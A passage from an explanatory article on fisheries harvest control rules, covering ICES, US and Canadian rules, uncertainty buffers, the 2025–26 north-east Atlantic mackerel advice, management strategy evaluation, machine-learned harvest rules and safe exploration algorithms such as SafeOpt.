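This line slopes towards a fishing rate of zero at zero biomass, so the rate is still well above zero when the stock reaches Blim. At that point a separate provision applies, and the scientists look for a catch that gives the stock an acceptable chance of recovering above Blim soon. If there is no such catch, they advise a catch of zero.

In the United States, eight regional councils write their own harvest rules under a federal law that requires annual catch limits and forbids a council to set them above the level its scientific committee recommends. That cap would have ruled out the last northern cod quotas if the scientists had recommended their own figures. For many Alaskan groundfish, the North Pacific council's rule allows the full fishing rate until spawning biomass falls to about 40% of its unfished level, then reduces the rate in a straight line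 to zero at a twentieth of that 40% level.

The table applies these shapes to the example stock, with a full rate of 0.2 in each. The ICES column assumes a Blim of 200 tonnes and a trigger point of 280.

| Estimated biomass (tonnes) | Canada | North Pacific | ICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 or more | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
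| 100 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

If r is really 0.2, the stock settles at 333 tonnes under the Canadian shape, 290 under the North Pacific one and 219 under the ICES one. The ICES shape looks the least careful because its trigger point is closest to its limit estimate, but ICES puts part of its caution into the full rate. For mackerel, it caps that rate at a value that gives the stock a 95% probability of staying above Blim in simulations where managers follow the rule.

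### Turning uncertainty into a buffer

The factor of 1.4 between 200 and 280 tonnes is a buffer for error in the biomass estimate. ICES calculates what it calls the precautionary level from the limit estimate:

precautionary level = limit estimate × exp(1.645 × σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the biomass estimate, and for small values it is close to the percentage error. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in one direction 5% of the time, so a stock estimated to be exactly at the precautionary level has a 5% chance of being below the limit estimate. ICES's guidelines suggest σ = 0.2 when an assessment gives no usable value, which puts the precautionary level at exp(1.645 × 0.2) = 1.39 times the limit. For mackerel, ICES used σ = 0.179 and a Blim of 3.07 million tonnes, which gave a precautionary level of 4.12 million tonnes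 that also serves as the trigger point.

The formula treats the limit estimate as exact, so the buffer protects against errors in estimating the state but not the limit. The default σ may also be too small. Edgar and colleagues found an average change between assessments of a factor of 1.4, which is as large as the default buffer. If the errors in successive assessments were independent, this would imply a σ of about 0.3 and a buffer of about 1.6. But successive assessments share much of their error, so the true σ is probably even higher.

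American scientists apply the buffer to the catch instead. They first estimate the overfishing level, the catch that would fish the stock at the rate for maximum sustainable yield. The managers then choose a probability of overfishing that they will accept:

allowed catch = overfishing level × exp(z × σ)

Here σ describes the error in the overfishing level, and z is the point on the standard normal distribution with the accepted probability below it. For 40%, z is −0.253. Federal guidelines cap this probability at 50% and recommend a lower one. At 50%, z is zero and there is no buffer, however poor the data are. The table gives the fraction of the overfishing level that the fleet may catch.

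| σ | 45% accepted | 40% accepted | 25% accepted | 5% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages the waters off Washington, Oregon and California, uses these three values of σ as its baselines for groundfish. The lowest is for stocks with good assessments and the highest for stocks with little more than catch records. The council accepts a probability of overfishing of no more than 45%. For the best-studied stocks, it originally set σ at 0.36, which Ralston and colleagues (2011) derived from differences between repeated assessments of the same stocks. It later raised the value to 0.5. The formula also gives the industry a reason to pay for better data. At an accepted probability of 40%, lowering a stock's σ from 2 to 0.5 increases the allowed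 catch by almost half.

The American 40% risk is less reckless than it sounds beside the 5% in the ICES formula, because the two percentages refer to different events. The 40% is the chance of fishing faster than the best rate, which reduces yield only slightly if the excess is small. The 5% is the chance that the stock has already fallen to a level where its reproduction suffers.

How reassuring that is depends on the source of the error. If it is mostly survey noise, years of overfishing and underfishing will tend to cancel out. If the scientists have misjudged the stock's productivity, there is a 40% chance that the fleet overfishes every year until somebody notices, and most of the protection has to come from the sloping line.

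### Have stocks under these rules done better?

In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, Hilborn and colleagues (2020) assembled trends for scientifically assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the target levels managers usually propose. Regions with less developed management fished their stocks about three times as hard, and those stocks were about half as abundant.

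That comparison cannot isolate the effect of harvest rules, because countries that assess their stocks and manage them intensively also tend to be rich, with the money to police their fleets and compensate people who stop fishing. The biomass trends used to measure outcomes also come from the same kinds of models that produced the phantom recoveries. But the average overestimate that Edgar and colleagues found is far too small to explain a threefold difference in fishing pressure.

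*Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries* (Melnychuk et al., 2021) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect because it follows individual stocks through time. Melnychuk and colleagues compiled the management histories of 288 assessed fisheries and estimated how each stock's trend changed after managers introduced a measure. Rebuilding plans had the largest effect on overfished stocks and lowered fishing pressure quickly. Harvest rules that tie the catch to biomass also reduced overfishing and helped stocks rebuild, as did ratifying international fishing agreements. The benefits grew as managers introduced more measures.

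Comparing a stock with its own past removes fixed differences, such as national wealth or the biology of the species, but not the bias that arises because managers choose when to act. They usually adopt a rebuilding plan when a stock looks its worst, and some of these stocks would have recovered anyway or were never as low as estimated. This bias affects biomass more than fishing pressure, which managers control much more directly, so the drop in fishing pressure is the more convincing result. A plan also does not guarantee recovery, as the New England groundfish showed.

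The global totals look worse than the average for assessed stocks. In its 2025 *Review of the State of World Marine Fishery Resources*, FAO classed 35.5% of 2,570 stocks as overfished, a share that has been rising by roughly one percentage point a year. That count gives a small, unassessed stock the same weight as a huge one. Sustainably fished stocks supplied 77% of landings. About 93% of stocks in the north-east Pacific were within sustainable levels, against 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. This fits the view that strict management works where governments apply it, though the two regions also differ in many other ways, including how many countries share the fish.

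### Mackerel and the limits of advice

North-east Atlantic mackerel has had good surveys, a regular assessment and a clear rule for decades, but the governments whose fleets catch it have not agreed on how to divide the catch. The coastal states are Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and the European Union, and Russia also fishes in international waters. Each sets its own quota, and ICES reports that the resulting catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39% since 2010. In 2018 the fleets caught 1.02 million tonnes against advice of 551,000. In 2024 they caught 898,000 tonnes against advice of 739,000, but stayed within the combined 991,000 tonnes that their governments had declared.

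A country that gives up 10,000 tonnes of catch bears the whole loss but shares the benefit of a larger stock with all the others. A harvest rule doesn't change that incentive unless the parties have also agreed on their shares and on some penalty for exceeding them.

In September 2025 ICES cut its catch advice by 70%, from 576,958 tonnes for 2025 to 174,357 for 2026. Its estimate of spawning biomass had hardly changed, from 2.77 million tonnes in the advice from ICES (2024) to 2.74 million a year later. But the stock went from above every reference point to below all of them, because the scientists had rebuilt their model in between. The limit reference point, Blim, rose from 2.0 million tonnes in the 2023 advice from ICES to 3.07 million after the 2025 revision. The new model assumed different natural mortality and raised the estimates of past biomass along with the reference points, so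 the change was partly one of scale. ICES attributed the cut to both a real decline and the revision.

ICES also published what it expected from other catches in 2026:

| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Basis | Forecast spawning biomass, 2026 (million tonnes) | Chance of being below Blim in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fishing | 2.78 | 39% |
| 174,357 | ICES advice | 2.75 | 50% |
| 299,010 | Sloping line alone | 2.73 | 57% |
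| 435,390 | Full rate | 2.71 | 65% |
| 755,143 | Same catch as 2025 | 2.65 | 79% |

Even a complete closure left a 39% risk. The reduction from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes came from the separate provision for stocks below Blim, whose guidelines ICES had just changed. PelAC (2026), a council of stakeholders that advises the EU on mackerel, herring and similar fish, complained that the ICES working group and the group that drafted the final advice had made conflicting recommendations, and traced the conflict to the new guidelines. So the parties had not settled the most important part of the rule long in advance. In Fish Focus' *Scottish mackerel fishermen slam catch advice for 2026*, Ian Gatt of the Scottish Pelagic Fishermen's Association blamed "absurdly cautious assumptions".

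The EU asked the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which is responsible for the region's international waters, to follow the advice. Most refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*. Norway, the UK, Iceland and the Faroes then set a total of 299,010 tonnes, the exact figure given by the sloping line. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reports that the Faroese government described this as following ICES's principle for the fishing rate. The number is in ICES's table, but ICES's rule does not permit a catch that size for a stock below Blim.

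Countries outside that agreement set their own quotas. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that Russia's was 67,548 tonnes. The commission's members responded by capping Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, and they barred their vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceed the cap or taking fish from them. The EU, the UK and Iceland also closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the agreed amount, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). These measures took effect only at the end of August.

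In *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), Norway's Institute of Marine Research put the expected total catch for 2026 at around 400,000 tonnes, about half the 2025 catch and more than double the advised catch. On ICES's figures, a catch of that size carried a risk of roughly 63% that the stock would be below Blim in 2027.

The next assessment was better than expected. It put spawning biomass in 2026 at 3.2 million tonnes, just above Blim, and ICES advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reported this as a 102% increase, while *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported an 11% cut. Both are right, since the first compares the figure with the previous advice and the second with what the fleets were actually catching. Most of the doubling comes from the stock crossing Blim, as the new advice is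 only 18% above the previous year's sloping-line figure, close to the 17% rise in estimated biomass.

Gatt told Strong that the improvement vindicated the states that had set the higher quota, but ICES's forecasts suggest otherwise. Catching 400,000 tonnes instead of repeating the 2025 catch should have added only about 70,000 tonnes to spawning biomass in 2026, but the new estimate was almost 500,000 tonnes above the forecast. The Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist, Are Salthaug, attributed the improvement to both the reduced catch and a fair number of two-year-old fish joining the spawning stock. Either the young fish or a revision of the estimate must account for most of the difference. That lends some support to Gatt's earlier complaint that the assumptions were too pessimistic, but a single good year is little evidence either way and cannot show that the larger catch was safe.

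The stock also remains inside the buffer. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) describes it as above the "precautionary limit", but it has passed only Blim. The precautionary level set in 2025 is 4.12 million tonnes, far above the new estimate. With a σ of 0.179, a stock estimated at 3.2 million tonnes has about a 40% chance of actually being below 3.07 million. Salthaug put the risk of falling below Blim in 2028 at 33% even if every country follows the advice.

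The four states have since tried to agree on more of the response in advance. In the *Agreed record of fisheries consultations between the Faroe Islands Iceland Norway* and the UK, they asked ICES to evaluate a long-term strategy in time for the talks on the 2027 quota. ICES would test each candidate rule by simulation. Its *Joint request HCRs Atlantic mackerel* lists what the states wanted to know about each rule, including the chance of staying above Blim in each of the first ten years and whether the advised catch would ever change suddenly, as it did in 2025 and 2026.

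## How are harvest rules tested before they are used?

The simulations that the four mackerel states requested use a method called management strategy evaluation. A computer simulates a fish stock managed under a candidate rule for several decades, then repeats the simulation many times with different random variation. Unlike with a real stock, scientists know the simulated stock's true size in every year, so they can count how often it fell below the limit under the rule.

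### One year inside the simulation

The imaginary stock is called the operating model. Suppose it is the productive stock from the earlier example, with r = 0.4 and a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes, and it now holds 400 tonnes. The computer first simulates a survey, including its error, and gets 480 tonnes. The estimation method that the managers intend to use combines this figure with earlier surveys and produces an estimate of 450 tonnes. The harvest rule applies a rate of 0.2 to this estimate and allows a catch of 90 tonnes. The simulated fleet takes 95 tonnes, since real fleets seldom match their quotas exactly. The operating model then removes 95 tonnes, adds the year's growth of 96, and begins the next year with 401.

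With r = 0.2, growth would have been 48 tonnes and the stock would have dropped to 353. The estimation method and the rule never receive the true biomass or the true r, so they can respond to the drop only through later surveys.

Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, in *Management strategy evaluation*, use "management strategy" to mean the data collection, analysis and harvest rule together. Others call this a management procedure. The simulation tests the whole strategy, including its mistakes. Unlike an ordinary forecast, it also lets the strategy react to new data. If a forecast holds the catch at 75 tonnes, the poorer stock dies out, but a manager with a sloping rule would have cut the catch long before that. Punt and colleagues point out that forecasts with fixed regulations overestimate risk for this reason.

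At the end of each run, scientists score the procedure. Punt and colleagues recommend reporting at least the average catch, the variation in catches and the effect on stock size. These goals conflict. Fishers want steady quotas, but Kirkwood and Smith, in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, warn that a cap on yearly quota changes may stop managers from reacting fast enough to a decline. The halfway rule for northern cod quotas was one such cap.

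### Why one operating model is not enough

A rule that does well in one operating model, or simulated fishery, may fail in another. The table shows the stock and yearly catch, in tonnes, that three rules eventually settle at in four operating models. Both sloping rules start to reduce fishing when the estimated stock falls to 400 tonnes and close the fishery at 200.

| Operating model | Constant rate of 0.2 | Sloping rule, full rate 0.2 | Sloping rule, full rate 0.1 |
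|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4, accurate estimates | stock 500, catch 100 | stock 500, catch 100 | stock 750, catch 75 |
| r = 0.4, estimates 50% too high | stock 250, catch 75 | stock 264, catch 78 | stock 625, catch 94 |
| r = 0.2, accurate estimates | both fall towards 0 | stock 333, catch 44 | stock 500, catch 50 |
| r = 0.2, estimates 50% too high | both fall towards 0 | stock 204, catch 32 | stock 264, catch 39 |

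A manager who tested only the top row would reject the most cautious rule because it gives up a quarter of the catch there. In the other three rows, that rule produces the largest catch and the largest stock. If all four rows are equally likely, the two sloping rules yield almost the same average catch, about 64 tonnes, but the cautious one leaves many more fish in the sea. A real evaluation would add random survey errors and good and bad years for recruitment, but the manager would face the same kind of choice.

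The effect of an error also depends on where in the loop it occurs. Under the sloping rule with a full rate of 0.2, the stock with r = 0.2 settles at 301 tonnes if the fleet exceeds every quota by 39%, as the mackerel fleets did on average. If the fleet obeys its quotas but the biomass estimates are 39% too high, the stock settles at 224 tonnes. The overestimate does more damage because it inflates the quota and also delays the rule's cuts. Someone who checked the survey, the estimation method and the rule separately could easily miss this.

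### The whaling commission's procedure

The International Whaling Commission developed the method after its older approach failed. Before 1982 it set catch limits from the best available estimate of each whale stock, aiming for maximum sustainable yield. Kirkwood and Smith report that its scientific committee had great difficulty agreeing on the state of the stocks, and that this was one of the main reasons the commission declared a moratorium on commercial whaling. The committee then spent the late 1980s and early 1990s designing a procedure that would work despite the disagreements.

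The commission first set its objectives: stable catch limits, a low risk of depleting a stock below 54% of carrying capacity, and the highest continuing yield. Protecting the stock took priority over the other two, and the procedure had to set a catch limit of zero whenever it estimated that a stock was below the 54% level. Kirkwood and Smith call that level essentially arbitrary and very conservative, and it may suit whales better than most fish.

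Each trial started with an unexploited whale population, applied a history of catches, and then let a candidate procedure manage the population for 100 years. The committee ran every trial at least 100 times. A short series of base-case trials used conventional population models and unbiased counts. Robustness trials violated these assumptions. In some, the whale counts were too high or too low, with a bias that grew over time. In others, the catch records were wrong, epidemics occurred, or the environment deteriorated so that productivity and carrying capacity declined.

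The committee recorded the lowest population in each run and the lowest population at which the procedure still allowed a catch. It also compared how long a depleted stock took to recover with how long it would have taken without whaling. This comparison separates serious mistakes from trivial ones, because wrongly allowing a tiny catch may delay recovery very little.

Five procedures reached the final comparison in 1991. All were cautious in design and performed satisfactorily, but they differed much more in the robustness trials than in the base cases. Kirkwood and Smith conclude that nobody can tell how cautious a procedure is by reading its objectives and formulas. Justin Cooke's winning procedure lowers the catch limit automatically when the population estimate is less precise. It relies on a simple population model, and making that model more realistic did not necessarily improve the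 results. This gives some support to Froese and Pauly's preference for simple models, though for a different reason. A model inside a tested procedure doesn't have to describe the population accurately, as long as it leads to acceptable catches.

According to Hammond and Donovan, the procedure took eight years to develop. The commission adopted it in 1994 but had still not applied it when Hammond and Donovan wrote. Norway did apply the procedure. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) tested a version of the core formula with a different target for stock size after 100 years. Changing the target makes the formula more or less cautious, and simulation cannot determine which target a government should choose.

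Scientists elsewhere were doing similar work. According to Punt and colleagues, such tests were first used to choose a rule for an actual fishery in South Africa, for anchovy.

### Which operating models to include

Kirkwood and Smith accept that any harvest rule will fail under some imaginable conditions, and argue that testers must judge how credible each hypothesis under which a rule fails is. They give most weight to a hypothesis supported by data for the same species and region, less to one supported only by data from a similar species or another region, and still less to one supported only by data from some other species or by theory. The whaling commission similarly demands less of a procedure in trials that it considers less plausible.

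Punt and colleagues recommend dividing the trials into a reference set, which counts most in the evaluation, and a robustness set of less likely cases. The range of cases should be wide enough that later data will usually narrow it. They also advise testers to check that the simulated assessments make errors as large as past assessments did. Real assessments disagree with one another so much that an evaluation in which the estimates are usually within 10% of the truth would make almost any rule look better than it is.

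Because the reference set largely determines the winning rule, and so the quotas, interested parties fight over it. *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures* (Butterworth, 2008) describes industry consultants and conservation groups contesting the operating models to favour short-term or long-term goals. In South Africa this stage tended to overrun, sometimes leaving time for only the most important robustness tests before the deadline for setting catches. The bargaining that harvest rules were meant to prevent had partly moved to an earlier stage. That still seems an improvement on northern cod, because the parties argue only once every few years, and about how the sea works rather than the next quota.

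Butterworth thinks the most important part of the process is getting the industry to accept future cuts in advance. South African scientists sometimes tuned a procedure so that quotas barely changed in its first year, as a "sweetener". From the late 1990s until Butterworth wrote, the country's decision-makers changed a procedure's recommendation only when new scientific information justified it.

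### Southern bluefin tuna and exceptional circumstances

For almost a decade, the countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna failed to agree on a total catch because they could not agree on the state of the stock. They then turned to simulation. That work began in 2002, according to *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010). The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) first used a tested procedure to guide its catches in 2011, and replaced it with the Cape Town Procedure for catches from 2021.

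The Cape Town Procedure uses three data series. The first is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats. The second estimates the number of two-year-olds through gene tagging, in which scientists take tissue from young fish, release them, and later look for the same DNA in the catch. The third uses DNA to find close relatives among sampled fish, because relatives are more common when there are fewer adults. Catch rates alone could hide a decline because of hyperstability, but the two genetic series do not depend on how easily boats find fish.

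CCSBT tuned the procedure to give a 50% chance of rebuilding spawning biomass to 30% of its original level. It runs the formula exactly as tested and keeps it separate from the stock assessment, which estimates how large the stock is and whether rebuilding has succeeded. This separation lets CCSBT use the assessment to detect when the stock has left the range covered by the tests.

Butterworth compares a tested procedure to an autopilot that managers must be able to override in conditions it was not designed for. Procedures usually allow this through an "exceptional circumstances" clause, which managers can invoke mainly when there is evidence that the stock has moved outside the range in which simulations showed the procedure to be robust. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* reserve the clause for cases where following the recommended catch would be highly risky or highly inappropriate,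 and forbid its use for small adjustments. If managers could override every recommendation they disliked, the tests would no longer apply to how the fishery is run.

In 2025 the commission's scientists found exceptional circumstances because the gene-tagging programme had changed and its future was uncertain. CCSBT (2025) reports that they still agreed to use the procedure to recommend catches for 2027 to 2029. This is consistent with the clause, which requires the scientists to judge how severe the problem is before they change anything and does not suspend the procedure automatically. The protection therefore depends on the judgment of people under pressure to produce a catch limit.

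Data can also stop arriving, for example when a survey ship breaks down. Butterworth advises agreeing on a default beforehand and testing that too. The whaling procedure gradually reduces the catch limit as the time since the last survey grows and allows larger catches when surveys are more precise, so whalers have a reason to pay for the surveys.

Exceptional circumstances occurred in South Africa's main fisheries more often than the simulations had predicted. Butterworth attributes this to basing the operating models on the stocks' past behaviour, which may not continue. Pélissié and colleagues found abrupt shifts in productivity, which suggests that the problem is general. Managers of the Pacific sardine fishery had to revise their rule, which depended on an estimated link between recruitment and the environment, when new information changed that estimate. Testers could widen the range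 of operating models to include more surprises, but Butterworth warns that the resulting rules would allow smaller catches and that the industry would object to such an arbitrary change. Butterworth would accept more frequent exceptions in return for agreement on the rule. For South African sardine and anchovy, whose numbers swing widely, scientists have reduced the drawbacks of frequent exceptions by also testing the emergency rules in simulation.

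Governments are still adopting procedures of this kind. A decade ago, Pacific bluefin tuna had fallen to 2.6% of its historic population. *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that the commission for the eastern Pacific approved a harvest strategy in September 2026 after ten years of research and mediation. The strategy permits slightly larger catches now and requires automatic cuts if the stock declines again. *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna* (Ligaiula, 2026) reports that the western Pacific commission has since adopted the same procedure, which will apply on both sides of the ocean from January 2027. *Pacific bluefin tuna management plan passes scientific tests, but recruitment risks remain* (PINA, 2026) identifies poor recruitment as the main remaining concern after testing.

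### Sablefish in British Columbia

Reference points, such as the limit estimate, depend heavily on the assessment model, as the mackerel revision showed. Cox, Kronlund and Benson (2013), in *The roles of biological reference points and operational control points*, dealt with this in the sablefish fishery off British Columbia by separating reference points from control points. Reference points express what managers want to avoid or achieve. Control points are the stock levels at which the harvest rule changes the fishing rate.

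In a simulation, testers can calculate the stock's true reference points and score the results against them. The control points are settings of the harvest rule, and managers can put them wherever the results are acceptable. A trigger point at 80% of some estimated biomass needs no biological justification if the stock rarely falls below its true limit when managers use that trigger. Managers also don't have to move the trigger every time a new model produces a new limit estimate.

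Cox and colleagues worked with the fishing industry and compared two precautionary rules. Both were likely to keep the stock above its limit, even in simulations where the assessment persistently overestimated the stock's biomass and productivity. The industry preferred the slightly less cautious rule, which avoided short-term losses of about CAN$2.7–10 million a year, or 10–50% of the value of the landings at the time.

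Cost could decide the matter partly because all the candidate procedures passed the safety test. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's summary of sablefish tests reports that each procedure had less than a 5% chance of breaching the limit over about 36 years in every scenario, so more caution would mostly cost money. The result applies only to overestimates as large as those in the simulations, and the savings come from a model rather than a comparison of real seasons. But this test is more relevant than one with random survey noise alone, because persistent overestimation was the error that did most harm to northern cod.

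In a later round of testing, Fisheries and Oceans Canada found that all the procedures, including the one in use with its 5.5% harvest rate, met their objectives across the reference set of operating models. According to the department's advice for 2025–26, the fishery's managers were still applying a tested procedure.

### Can a simulation measure a small risk?

In *Simulation-based management strategy evaluation: ignorance disguised as mathematics?*, Rochet and Rice (2009) consider the method a real advance but object to the precision of its results. When scientists do not know a quantity's value, they replace it with a probability distribution, but specifying a distribution takes more knowledge than specifying an average. The estimated chance of a collapse then depends on the tail of that distribution, where observations are fewest.

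To show the size of the problem, they fitted three standard curves to past estimates of spawning biomass for four stocks. For Baltic sprat, the chance of being below the limit was 7.3% with a normal curve, 2.4% with a gamma curve and 1.7% with a lognormal curve. The data gave little reason to prefer any of them, since the observations were only four or five times as probable under the best-fitting curve as under the worst. If managers accept a risk of 5%, the stock fails with the normal curve and passes with the other two, so the result depends on an almost arbitrary choice.

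The other three stocks are less worrying. For Icelandic saithe, the data were more than 2,000 times as probable under the lognormal curve as under the normal curve, so a careful analyst would probably reject the normal one. That figure overstates the evidence, because biomass changes little from one year to the next. The gamma and lognormal curves fit all four stocks about equally well, and the risks they give differ by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, which still means that a reported risk of 4% could as easily be 6%.

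Rochet and Rice also object to averaging over operating models. If a collapse has a 2% chance in one model and a 60% chance in another, the average is 31%, which is wrong in both. They suggest that every evaluation should state how many of its parameters came from relevant data, how many from other studies and how many from guesses. They think simulations are good at eliminating bad rules but poor at ranking the rest. They also think a simple rule that adapts and that fishers obey may cope better with surprises than the rule with the best score.

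Butterworth, Bentley and colleagues (2010) replied in *Purported flaws in management strategy evaluation*. They agree that small probabilities are hard to estimate, but say that the evaluation is mainly meant to compare procedures and check their robustness, not to measure absolute risk. They reject one of Rochet and Rice's technical arguments, about a method of resampling data. Rochet and Rice also worried that simulations can test only procedures that need no human intervention, but Butterworth and colleagues would keep experts out of the yearly advice, where they are liable to respond to noise, and use them in reviews every few years.

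The reply is convincing where scientists are comparing rules, because a simulation that understates the danger by the same factor for every candidate does not change their order. But many users rely on the absolute number, including ICES for mackerel and the Canadian government for sablefish. Kraak, Kelly and colleagues (2010) take a similar view to Rochet and Rice in *On scientists' discomfort in fisheries advisory science*, regarding the middle of the simulated range as fairly robust and the tails as a pitfall. Even the ranking of rules can depend on how much weight each operating model gets, since the two sloping rules in the table of four operating models change places depending on the row.

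The northern cod case supports Butterworth and colleagues' view of judgment, because yearly discretion let scientists doubt the low surveys and trust the high one. Rochet and Rice (2010) replied in *Comment on "Purported flaws in management strategy evaluation"*, where they again called the method valuable when people implement it appropriately and questioned whether they always had. By then the two sides disagreed more about practice than principle. Punt and colleagues, including Butterworth, later acknowledged that a poorly conducted evaluation may serve managers less well than the traditional best assessment.

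### Harvest rules found by machine learning

An evaluation can compare only the rules that someone has thought of. *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to search for new ones. The simulated fishery was based on walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta's lakes. It had 20 age classes, and each year had a 2.5% chance of recruitment 10 to 30 times the usual level.

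The study followed Memarzadeh and Boettiger in treating the fishery as partially observed, meaning that the decision-maker sees only an imperfect summary of its state. Many small fish can weigh as much as a few large ones, but the best catch may differ between the two cases. One neural network received a biomass reading with a 10% error and chose the fraction of fish to remove that year. Another also received the mean weight of the fish. Training took less than two hours on a single graphics processor.

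The researchers compared the networks with the best constant rate, the Canadian sloping rule at its standard 40% and 80% settings, and a sloping rule with computer-optimised settings. They ran each rule 500 times for 1,000 simulated years. One score counted the total catch, another favoured steady catches, and a third counted only large "trophy" fish. The averages below can be compared only within a column.

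| Rule | Total catch | Steady catches | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard Canadian rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Optimised sloping rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, biomass only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, biomass and mean weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch, the networks did no better than a sloping rule with well-chosen settings. That rule beat the standard Canadian settings by about 11%. The improvement is real, because an average over 500 runs has an error of only about 1. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues regard the differences in total catch as negligible because they are no larger than the standard deviation between runs, about 25. That figure measures how much the catch varies by chance from one run to another, so it shows only that a manager with one lake might never notice the improvement.

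Mean weight helped only with trophy fish, where the network that used it scored 32% higher than the best alternative. It had learned to leave the fish alone after a huge recruitment until they were large, and then take up to about three-quarters of them in a burst. The advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the search missed better settings for the sloping rule. A sloping rule with a trigger point close to zero can imitate a constant rate almost exactly, so a fully optimised one should never score below the constant rate, but here it scored 89 against 96. The search must also have missed better settings for the network that saw only biomass.

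These scores also leave out much of what the whaling commission tested. None directly penalises a fall below a limit. The rule optimised for total catch removes as much as 63% of the fish each year when they are abundant, compared with 13% for the best constant rate. The researchers trained and scored each rule in the same simulated population, with the same small and unbiased survey error. A network that limits fishing until a strong year class appears and then takes most of it depends on growth rates and on huge recruitments coming about once in 40 years, and it was not trained on a lake where either is different.

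## How do learning algorithms stay within limits they do not know?

The networks that searched for walleye harvest rules trained on a simulated lake, so they could overfish without harming anything. A program that learns on a real machine needs protection from its early mistakes. Several algorithms provide this protection, and all of them require people to supply some knowledge in advance, such as a starting set of safe actions or a bound on how fast harm can increase.

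### Constraints on average, at every step and throughout learning

Much of this work uses a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward and a cost for each step, and a budget d for the total cost. In the version that Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, an episode has a fixed number of steps, and the learner has to

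maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

A driving program, for example, might incur a cost of 1 for every step in which the car touches an obstacle.

This constraint limits only an average. Suppose d is 1 and a policy has a cost of 0 in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 50 in the other. Its expected cost is 0.5, which is within the budget, even though the bad episode may have wrecked the car. A constraint that applies at every step would forbid that episode. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that a policy that is safe at every step is also safe on average, but the reverse need not hold.

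Many algorithms for constrained decision processes satisfy their constraints only once they have finished learning, so they do not qualify as safe exploration. Two algorithms from 2026, SOOPER and SBSRL, do qualify, but they offer safety only on average. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) lists approaches with weaker requirements. Some allow a fixed budget of violations in exchange for faster progress, and others require only the final answer to be safe.

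Guarantees of this kind usually hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses a small δ. The same δ gives much weaker protection if it applies to each step rather than to the whole of learning, since a 1% risk at each of 1,000 independent steps would make at least one violation almost certain.

### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies its constraint to every trial. According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, researchers have used it and its variants to tune controllers, teach robots and adjust deep brain stimulation. Each trial is a single choice, such as a controller setting, and the learner sees the result before it makes the next one. The original method keeps performance above a threshold. Restated for harm that must stay below a limit, it works like this:

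1. Begin with a set of actions that people already know to be safe.
2. Use the measurements so far to calculate an upper bound on the harm from each action.
3. Add an untried action to the safe set if its harm would stay under the limit even if harm rose from a nearby safe action at the steepest possible rate.
4. Among the safe actions that might be the best or might enlarge the set, try the one whose result is most uncertain, and return to step 2.

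Suppose that the harm limit is 1.0 and that action 2 is safe. The learner tries it and measures a harm of 0.3, plus or minus 0.1, so the true harm is at most 0.4. The designer has assumed that harm changes by no more than 0.2 per unit of action. (Mathematicians call such a maximum slope a Lipschitz constant.) For any action a above 2, the harm is then at most

0.4 + 0.2 × (a − 2)

This reaches 1.0 at a = 5, so the learner can certify every action from 2 to 5 after trying only one of them.

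The learner then tries action 5, the edge of its safe set. If harm really rises by 0.1 per unit, the harm there is 0.6. A measurement of 0.6 gives an upper bound of 0.7, which extends the safe set to 6.5. Further trials extend it to 7.25 and then to about 7.6, and the steps keep halving, so the set never grows past 8. The learner stops short of the true limit of 9 because the harm at action 8 is 0.9, and adding the possible error of 0.1 brings the upper bound to the harm limit of 1. More precise measurements would let it get closer to 9.

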